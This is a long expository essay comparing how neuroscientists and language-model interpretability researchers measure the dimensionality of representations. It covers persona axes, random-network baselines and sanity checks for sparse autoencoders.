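Even if ten components account for most of the activity of several hundred neurons, the circuit may compute with more or fewer than ten variables. Short recordings of simple tasks yield few components almost whatever the circuit is doing, and a circuit can spread a single variable over many dimensions. AI researchers now face the same question, because some have reported that the characters a language model can play vary mainly along a few axes.

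### Counting dimensions

The most common measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the principal components, it is

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four components with a variance of 5 each give a D of 20²/100, or 4. If the variances are 14, 4, 1 and 1, the total is still 20, but D falls to 400/214, or about 1.9, because one component dominates. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that an extra component with a tiny variance hardly changes D but would add one to a strict count of components. They cite earlier evidence that the D largest components typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

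A low D can be weak evidence that a system computes with few variables. A long random walk that is equally likely to step in any direction has a D of only 2.5, because the variance of its kth component falls off as 1/k².

D also depends on how much data went in. For P inputs and Q recorded neurons, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/(measured D) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true D)

which holds when all three numbers are large and no input or neuron is much stronger than the rest. If the true dimensionality is 100, the formula gives:

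| Inputs | Neurons recorded | Measured D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 29 |
| 50 | All of a very large number | 33 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 63 |
| 1,000 | All of a very large number | 91 |

With only 50 inputs, recording every neuron barely reduces the bias in the estimated dimensionality. Researchers studying a language model are usually in this position, because they can read every unit but have to choose a limited set of texts. The bias arises because the standard calculation includes terms that pair an input or a neuron with itself. Chun and colleagues leave those terms out, and also offer a version that corrects only for the limited number of inputs. When they applied their estimator to brain recordings and a large language model, the result no longer depended on the sample size.

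The variety of the inputs matters as well as their number. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in neural activity when monkeys performed several tasks. Two to four components were enough for any single task. All the tasks together required about five in motor and somatosensory cortex and eight in premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements.

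### How a simple task limits the count

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) argued that many experiments find few dimensions because their tasks limit how many can appear. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) developed this argument in detail in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*.

Suppose a monkey makes one reach that lasts for a time T, and the population's activity takes a time τ to change appreciably. The path of the activity can turn in a new direction only about once every τ, so its dimensionality cannot exceed

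√(2/π) · T/τ

In one monkey, T was 600 milliseconds and τ was 126 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 3.8. If the monkey reaches in all directions, the limit is multiplied by a second factor, √(2/π) · 2π/Δ, where Δ is how far the angle must change before activity changes appreciably. Here Δ was 1.82 radians, so the second factor is 2.8. The product is 4T/(τΔ), or about 10.5. Gao and colleagues call this limit the neural task complexity. With more task variables, each contributes its range divided by the distance over which activity stays similar. If the experiment consists of P separate stimuli with no smooth relation between them, the limit is P.

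| Monkey | Neurons recorded | Task-complexity limit | Measured D |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

A measured D close to the number of neurons would be a reason to record more neurons, while a D close to the task limit would be a reason to use a harder task. One can say that the circuit itself restricts the activity only when D is far below both. Gao and colleagues conclude that D in their recordings is close to the task limit, and they predict that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in motor cortex would not raise D above that limit. They support this by showing that the dimensionality of parts of the data hardly changed when they discarded up to two thirds of the neurons.

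Gao and colleagues describe the activity as high-dimensional as the constraints allow. This slightly overstates the result, since monkey G's activity reached only 53% of its limit. The limit also depends on the neurons as well as the task, because τ and Δ come from the neurons. If motor cortex changes slowly because of how it computes, the limit already reflects some of the circuit's organisation. The argument still isn't circular, because activity can fall far below the limit. Gao and colleagues describe a fast network that does so because it amplifies only a few patterns, while random activity that is smooth but otherwise unstructured reaches the limit.

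Their theory also predicts that the number of neurons needed to recover the shape of the activity grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity, as long as the activity is spread over many neurons. The original experiments' plots from a hundred neurons may therefore be fairly accurate pictures of what the brain does in a simple task, but they don't show how many variables it could use in a harder one. *How the brain might work* (2017) similarly warns that low-dimensional signals may be an artifact of overly simple tasks.

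### Random networks also look low-dimensional

Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, ask whether a circuit needs any special organisation to produce such low numbers. In their model, N neurons have random connections:

hᵢ + dhᵢ/dt = Jᵢ₁r₁ + Jᵢ₂r₂ + … + Jᵢₙrₙ + fᵢ

Here hᵢ is the current into neuron i, and the neuron's firing rate rᵢ is an S-shaped function of that current. The connections Jᵢⱼ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N. The external inputs fᵢ are also random, but they stay constant as long as the animal's situation does. If g is above 1 and the inputs are not too strong, the activity fluctuates chaotically around a fixed average pattern.

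Over an unlimited time, these fluctuations would occupy a number of dimensions proportional to N. A real recording is much shorter. Activity takes about one autocorrelation time τ to yield an independent sample, so a recording of length T contains only about T/τ of them. When T is much longer than τ, the formula of Zhao and colleagues amounts to

1/D(T) ≈ 1/D(∞) + τ/T

This formula has the same form as the one for a limited number of inputs, with independent moments in place of inputs. In cortex τ is often around 100 milliseconds and a reach takes about a second, so T/τ is about 10. Two networks with long-run dimensionalities of 50 and 500 would then have measured dimensionalities of 8.3 and 9.8, a difference of only about 1.5.

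For windows longer than τ, the random network with 800 neurons and g set to 3 produced dimensionalities as low as those in Gao and colleagues' monkey data. For shorter windows, its results did not match the data, probably because the model leaves out details of how single neurons respond.

The match is only weak evidence for random wiring. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that at these durations all their predictions fall within a range of about three dimensions and differ only marginally from what independent neurons would give. They also advise caution about strong inputs, where the theory is least reliable. But the result does mean that low dimensionality cannot be used as evidence that the wiring is special.

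Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison for the number of situations, or contexts, that an animal experiences. In the random network, the dimensionality of the average patterns rises with the number of contexts just as it does with time. The prediction came close to counts from monkey prefrontal cortex in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex* (Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues, 2020). This comparison is less exact, because those counts are the number of components that explain 80% of the variance, and Zhao and colleagues had to assume that each image in the task was a separate context.

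They suggest several measurements that could reveal more about the wiring:

- In a random network, stronger input first raises the long-run dimensionality of the fluctuations, by up to about 50%, and then lowers it. To see this, an experimenter would have to hold the situation constant for a long time.
- The average patterns in two situations should stay about as similar as the inputs that produced them. This mostly tests assumptions about single neurons.
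- The directions of the fluctuations should change much more between situations than the averages do. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices in the two situations, the overlap tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/√(tr Σ₁² · tr Σ₂²) is 1 when they match. With strong inputs it can drop a long way even when the inputs have a correlation of 0.95.
- The dimensionality of the average patterns should grow with the number of situations at a predictable rate.

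The third looks most useful, because it depends on the correlations between neurons. If a real circuit kept its fluctuations in the same directions while its inputs changed, it would have some organisation that the random network lacks. Zhao and colleagues also ask experimenters to report dimensionality for several window lengths, along with τ, because the duration of a recording means little without τ.

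### Recordings with thousands of dimensions

Other experiments have found far more dimensions. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice that were looking at natural images. With so many neurons, ordinary PCA would find many components that were only noise, so they used cross-validated PCA, which requires showing each image twice. The analyst finds a component **u** from the responses to the first showing, and then averages this product over the images:

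(**u** · **x**₁)(**u** · **x**₂)

where **x**₁ and **x**₂ are the population's responses to the two showings, after subtraction of the mean. Noise that differs between the showings cancels in the average, so only the variance due to the images remains. For a direction with a signal variance of 2 and a noise variance of 3, ordinary PCA would report 5 and cross-validated PCA would report about 2.

The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n. Stringer and colleagues found the same pattern after whitening the images, so it did not come simply from the statistics of natural scenes. They also proved that if the variances fell off more slowly, the responses could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the activity. The visual cortex therefore seems to use about as many dimensions as smoothness permits, which is close to what Gao and colleagues said about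 motor cortex. The numbers of dimensions differ so much largely because natural images vary in far more ways than eight reaches do.

Whether a 1/n variance spectrum counts as high-dimensional depends on the measure. With 10,000 components, its participation ratio is only 58, but about 3,760 components are needed to explain 90% of the variance.

The exact law is less certain than the large number of dimensions. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar law in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons. Pospisil and Pillow's *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* reanalyses the mouse data and finds that the variance of the later components falls faster than 1/n. If so, the leading components hold more of the signal than Stringer and colleagues thought.

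In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) went further and recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. The dimensionality of the activity kept growing as they included more neurons, and showed no sign of a limit. Vaziri, who led the work, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier estimates were low because researchers could not record enough neurons.

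This seems to contradict the prediction that extra neurons would add nothing, but that prediction is about activity averaged over repeated trials of one task, and it assumes that the extra neurons behave like those already recorded. Manley and colleagues attribute the growth to internal variables with no immediate connection to behaviour, which averaging over trials would mostly remove. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* reports that activity has more dimensions between stimuli than in response to them, which fits this explanation.

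The choice of measure probably matters here too. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons. For very large recordings, researchers often count reliable components instead. In the method that *Dynamic neuronal ensembles encode burst-suppression revealed by cortex-wide optical-electrical interfaces* describes, the analyst splits the neurons into two sets, finds patterns that the sets share, and keeps those that stand out from shuffled data when tested on times not used to find them. This method counts weak and strong patterns equally. If the 1/n law continued from 10,000 neurons to a million, the participation ratio would only rise from 58 to 126, while the number of components needed for 90% of the variance would rise to about 237,000.

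### Many dimensions, few variables

High dimensionality doesn't rule out a computation with few variables, either. Manley and colleagues found that half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour. A few components could therefore control what the animal does while thousands of others account for the rest of the variance. This is a reasonable reply to arguments from the large recordings, but a correlation with behaviour does not show that behaviour depends on those sixteen dimensions alone.

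The contrast is clearer in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*. Two monkeys pushed on a fixed handle to follow 11 or 12 patterns of force. The experimenters recorded about 1,000 neurons in motor cortex, as well as spinal motor neurons, which drive the muscles. Activity was low-dimensional in the motor neurons but high-dimensional in motor cortex. Both were involved in the same task, so its simplicity can't explain the difference.

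A single variable can occupy many dimensions. Suppose a population represents only the direction of an animal's head, and its activity changes noticeably with every 0.5 radians of rotation. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, this one angle could occupy as many as ten dimensions, because each group of neurons responds to its own narrow range of directions.

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, distinguishes embedding dimensionality, the number of dimensions the activity spreads over, from intrinsic dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activity lies. A sheet of paper folded into a crane has an embedding dimensionality of three and an intrinsic dimensionality of two. In rats, the activity of grid cells, which help track location, spreads over about six dimensions of a space with over a hundred, but lies on a doughnut-shaped surface with only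 two. The participation ratio measures only the spread, so it would miss this two-dimensional surface. Perich considers all these numbers valid and worries that arguing about which is right could distract neuroscientists from the computation.

### The assistant axis

Companies train language models to play a helpful assistant, but the models can play other characters too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how these characters differ inside the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model to help draw up 275 roles, such as bard, consultant and ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and paired each instruction with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model rated whether each response was fully, partly or not at all in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the words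 of the suitable responses to get a vector for each role, and applied PCA to the vectors.

Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance between roles. Roles like bohemian and trickster were at one end of the first component, and roles like evaluator and analyst were at the other. The model's ordinary assistant character was close to the evaluator and analyst end, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading components.

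The way the roles were chosen is a bigger problem for this result than their number. With every unit recorded and 275 roles, a true dimensionality of 20 would appear as about 19, and 1,000 as about 216, according to the formula of Chun and colleagues. So if the true number were in the hundreds, the analysis should have found many more dimensions than it did. But the formula assumes that the roles were drawn at random from all possible characters, and these came from a list that a language model helped write. A list containing only professions might well produce a different first component.

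Averaging is a more serious concern. Suppose the role accounts for only 5% of the variance between single responses, and everything else varies independently. Averaging 1,200 responses for each role would raise that share to about 98%. Averaging helps reveal the effect of a role, much as neuroscientists average over trials to find the effect of a stimulus, but it makes the activity look simpler than it is. Lu and colleagues found that the components from their role analysis explained just 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 ordinary chat responses. They think the rest probably concerns content and syntax. It would be more accurate to call the average differences between roles low-dimensional than to call the model's activity low-dimensional.

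The way Lu and colleagues built the vectors may also have favoured an assistant axis. A role could contribute two vectors, one for responses fully in character and another for responses in which the model still called itself an AI. They ran PCA on between 377 and 463 vectors, so at least 102 of the 275 roles contributed both. Each pair differs mainly in how much the model remained the assistant, which adds variance along that axis. The result does not depend entirely on this choice, because when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the first component again separated assistant-like traits, such as calm and methodical, from traits like flippant and bitter.

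Evidence from different models is less independent than it looks. Role positions along the first component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, but all the models received the same roles and questions. A version of Gemma without assistant training gave nearly the same components as the trained version, but Lu and colleagues had it process responses the trained version had written, so the similarity could come from the texts.

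For their later experiments, they defined the assistant axis as the average assistant activation minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, so this definition is not evidence that being an assistant is one-dimensional. The same applies to a refusal direction or any other direction obtained from two averages. The axis's cosine with the first principal component, which was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, is more informative. A random vector with the same covariance as the roles would typically have a cosine of about the square root of that component's share of the variance, or 0.55 if the share were 30%.

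Replacing the 275 characters with 275 topics, or with instructions about format, would test the few-axis claim more directly, provided the questions, averaging and PCA stayed the same. If 4 to 19 components again explained 70% of the variance, the low number would reflect the averaging, or how the model responds to instructions in general, and would be weak evidence about personas. A second control could assign the responses to made-up roles at random, to measure how much structure remains by chance after averaging.

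Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, instead translated the prompts. They calculated the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using a random subset of 30 roles and 50 questions. In English, the resulting axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. So 30 roles are enough to find the axis, although they cannot reveal more than 30 dimensions.

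Across the other languages, the cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation between runs explains little of the low Swahili value, since two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. Correcting for this variation in both languages would raise 0.378 only to about 0.41. Poor translation could explain more, because Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts with a language model and nobody checked the translations.

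The axes still have a lot in common. Among 29 languages other than Chinese, the average cosine between two axes was 0.785. If every pair had this cosine, a single shared direction would account for 79% of the axes' total squared length. English prompts alone could not have revealed the remaining 21% of the variation, just as a single reaching task could not reveal the extra dimensions that monkeys' premotor cortex uses across several tasks.

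## Do features found in language models beat random networks and random directions?

Zhao and colleagues found that a network with random connections can match the low dimensionality of some brain recordings. AI researchers can randomise a model's weights in seconds and rerun the whole analysis to see which results remain, which neuroscientists cannot do with a monkey's synapses. These tests have cast doubt on some popular measures. Features from trained models usually score higher than features from random networks or random dictionaries, but often by a disappointingly small margin.

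### The dead salmon

The best-known warning of this kind comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

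At that threshold, about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass from noise alone. Finding 16 is not very surprising, because smoothing the images makes neighbouring voxels tend to pass or fail together. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds.

The salmon showed the danger of skipping the correction, not that brain scanning is worthless or that most neuroscientists skipped it. In the journal article that followed the original poster, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 74% had made the correction. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the poster was aimed at "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics".

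The correction also does not fix a related error. If a researcher selects voxels because they correlate with some score, and then reports that correlation from the same data, the figure will be too high. Accuracy will also be too high if someone searches tens of thousands of SAE latents for the best match to a label and reports that latent's accuracy on the texts used for the search.

### Random networks as a null model

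*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a version of BERT, an early language model, whose weights were all set to random values. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each sentence and applied PCA at every layer. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

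The paper acknowledges that the correlations would not survive a correction for multiple tests. A probe's success on a random network can be harder to dismiss, because the network's activations contain information about the text, while the salmon's voxels contained only noise. The random network still gives each word a fixed vector, so the average over a sentence is a scrambled record of its words, and a probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. A probe that beats random guessing therefore does not show that the model learned anything about sentiment.

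The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies on a score such as probe accuracy. The p-value formula is the same as for surrogate data, with randomised networks in place of surrogate datasets, so 20 copies are enough to reach p < 0.05.

The paper lists several things one can randomise, and each asks a different question:

| What the researcher changes | What the comparison asks |
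|---|---|
| All the weights | Did training add anything to what the text and the architecture provide? |
| All the layers, but not the word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the trained word vectors? |
| One block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| The orientation of the activation space, by a random rotation | Is the result tied to individual units? |
| The labels | Would the method find a pattern for any labelling? |
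| The amount of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | When did the result appear? |

The wrong baseline can make the test useless. For example, a linear probe works equally well after the activations are rotated, because its weights can be rotated to match. Rotating the activations can therefore test a claim about single neurons but not a claim about directions.

The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random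 layers.

The third probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which explained about 45% of the variance on their own. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, which is large mainly because the random copies differ so little from one another. The model has learned some geography, but most of the information the probe uses comes from the word vectors.

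### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked the same question about SAEs. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the activations of several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
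- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a word appeared

They scored the latents by sampling 100 from each SAE and having a language model describe what activated each one. The language model then used the description to judge whether the right words in a text had been highlighted. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier result that such scores distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

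The control kept the trained layers and removed only the fixed link between a word and its vector, yet its latents became almost impossible to describe. The random networks kept only that link and still produced latents that were easy to describe, so a fixed vector for each word is enough to produce such latents.

In an untrained Pythia model, for example, one latent responds to the word "trainers" whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. A description of this latent can be accurate, but only because the description names a word.

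Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the networks. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a latent's total activation that fall on each distinct token, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy of the tokens a latent responds to is zero if it responds to a single token, and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it generally stayed low. High entropy alone is not evidence of an abstract feature, because the control had the highest entropy and its latents were meaningless. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, which is more telling than entropy alone. Averaging the scores over all latents had hidden these latents.

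Random networks do so well partly because text is already sparse. Each position holds only one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If **z** is a sparse list of features and D is the matrix of their directions, the activation is **x** = D**z**. A random layer W turns this into W**x** = (WD)**z**, which has new directions but the same sparse list. An SAE can find that list whether or not W has been trained. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that passing data through a small random network with a nonlinearity could even make the data look sparser.

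They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite work on transformers trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In chess, a concept such as a knight fork depends on the whole position, so it can't be identified from any single token. Concepts of that kind would also make a better test for language models.

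### A test with known features

A random network shows what the text and the architecture contribute, but not whether the SAE finds the right directions. Nobody knows the right directions in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the activations were made.

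In the easier version, all features were equally common. Three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. TopK allows exactly k active latents for each activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule leaves training less room to find other solutions.

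In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The 7–9% figure sounds worse than it is because Korznikov and colleagues made some features far more common than others. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The rarest features appear about once in 300,000 activations. An SAE that misses them may still describe typical activations reasonably well, but that would be little help to someone looking for a rare feature such as deception.

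The setting is also hard. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the standard result that the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of d is proportional to k log(d/k). With natural logarithms, k log(d/k) is about 102 here, almost equal to the number of dimensions available. For an SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents out of 73,728, it is about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. Real SAEs may therefore have an easier task, if their size matches the true number of features. However, TopK's success in the easier version shows that the problem was solvable, so the other three types reached a good reconstruction with the wrong features.

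TopK also did best on a separate benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK.

### Freezing parts of the dictionary

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. They made three baselines:

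- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move during training, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They scored these baselines in four ways. They measured reconstruction by explained variance. To test interpretability, they had a language model predict from a latent's description which of 100 texts activated it, in a test like Heap and colleagues'. For probing, they trained a classifier to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from the best one or five latents. For editing, they changed the latents active on a word such as "Paris" to try to make the model place the city in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

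The headline comparisons are 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the full SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these scores come from different baselines. For the BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the full results, apart from interpretability, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
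|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing, but each does poorly on the other task. On the interpretability test, where guessing gives 0.5, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

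Some gaps also matter more than they appear to. With five latents, the trained SAE's probes were wrong 15% of the time and the frozen decoder's were wrong 20% of the time. At layer 19, the error rates were 10% for the trained SAE and 17% for the best baseline, so the baseline made 70% more mistakes.

The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first part completely and pass the second completely. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, which makes it close to useless for editing. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can conclude very little from their close match with the baselines there.

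The results in an appendix to the paper are less dramatic than its headline claim. Across two types of SAE, three layers and five versions of the baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Because there were only three training runs per version, some of the differences that were not significant may also be real.

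### Why random parts can score well

The first reason is that the unfrozen parts still learn. In the SAE with a frozen decoder, the encoder has about 170 million weights, all trained. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder controls, so random decoder directions need not lower either score much. Editing also uses the decoder, and the SAE with a frozen decoder did badly on that test. We would expect these results if learning matters and each test depends on particular parts of the SAE.

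The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

**w** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

where **r** is the random start and **u** is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose **u**. So a latent that starts out unrelated to a feature can end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points. This is correct if reaching a feature means matching it exactly, but a latent can be useful without doing that.

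Their own results suggest that learning even a small part of each direction improves the SAE considerably. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, less than 10% of each direction's squared length could change, yet the SAE explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.681 on editing. With similar but fixed random directions, it explained 43% and scored 0.562.

Another common explanation, that a huge random dictionary is bound to contain something close to any useful direction, depends on how concentrated the activations are. It is false in the full space of 2,304 dimensions, where the nearest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature typically has a cosine of only about 0.09. But if the activity varied in only 15 dimensions, roughly the effective number that Reblitz-Richardson found at one token position in another model, the nearest would have a cosine of about 0.85. The frozen decoder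 in the table benefits from this concentration because its random directions have the same covariance as the activations. It explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for random directions drawn with all directions equally likely.

A similar effect can mislead people who inspect latents by eye. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the texts that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron. Texts on similar subjects have similar activations, so the texts that score highest along almost any direction may well have something in common.

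These results don't show that SAE latents are meaningless. If a random dictionary nearly matches a trained one on a test, the trained one may have found nothing, or the test may be unable to detect what it found. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Better measures

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides direct evidence that the tests are part of the problem. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those features. One benchmark measures whether deleting latents can remove a misleading association from a probe, such as between being a doctor and being male. On that benchmark, a dictionary of exactly the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 SAEs.

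Probing did much better, since SAEs that had recovered the features more accurately usually scored higher. But the test was often so easy that SAEs of very different quality got similar scores. When a probe had to detect a single feature from 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE to see how much the scores vary by chance. In the probing test, two single scores need to differ by about 0.035 with one latent, or 0.012 with five, before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues report a gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder of 0.029 with one latent, which is below the threshold, and 0.052 with five, which is more than four times the threshold. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from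 a different SAE and do not include differences between training runs. Still, they suggest that the paper's headline probing result comes from a noisy version of the test, and that the less noisy test with five latents shows a clear benefit from training. Chanin recommends a newer probing benchmark that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

Trained dictionaries also beat random ones on tasks further from the usual benchmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match related items in knowledge graphs, mathematical libraries and biomedical vocabularies. The researchers decided in advance to keep their title only if the SAE significantly beat a random dictionary of the same size on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. On the biomedical tasks, which they added later, the SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random dictionary, on a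 scale where 1 means the correct match always comes first. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's raw activations on these tasks.

Fixing the rule in advance makes this comparison stronger evidence, but the random dictionary was at a disadvantage. The researchers matched the average number of active latents, at about 125, but not how that number varied. The random dictionary typically had only 50 latents active at a time, and 11% of its latents were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

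*SAE-Audit* (2026) compares the number of features needed to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. In one task, predicting sample size, a regression that favours short lists kept 107 SAE latents but 408 random directions. A random dictionary can contain much of the same information but spread it over more directions, which makes it less useful to someone who wants to read the list.

A dictionary built from a model's own weights is a harder baseline to beat than random directions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds one with 16,000 concepts from the matrix that Gemma 3-4B uses to score possible next tokens. This requires no text or further training. On a standard probing test, the dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy, and it matched the SAE when probes could use 50 latents. The matrix is a product of the model's training, so the result does not suggest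 that the concepts are artifacts. But an SAE that beats random directions on probing may only be finding information that anyone could read from the model's weights.

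## Are the circles and curves found inside language models real variables?

Several language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and at least one represents the number of characters in a line of text along a twisted curve. A plot of such a shape is weak evidence that the shape is a real variable, because PCA produces loops from any data that change smoothly. Neuroscientists have made a stronger case for two curved shapes in the brain. One is a ring of activity that follows the direction of an animal's head, and the other is a torus, or doughnut-shaped surface, in the activity of grid cells, each of which fires at places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor.

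### Finding holes in a cloud of points

A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction. According to an old theory, the connections between such cells allow only a ring of stable states, called a ring attractor. Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit*, set out what this theory predicts. Activity pushed off the ring should quickly return to it. If the circuit keeps track of direction by adding up turns of the head, equal turns should move the activity equal distances around the ring.

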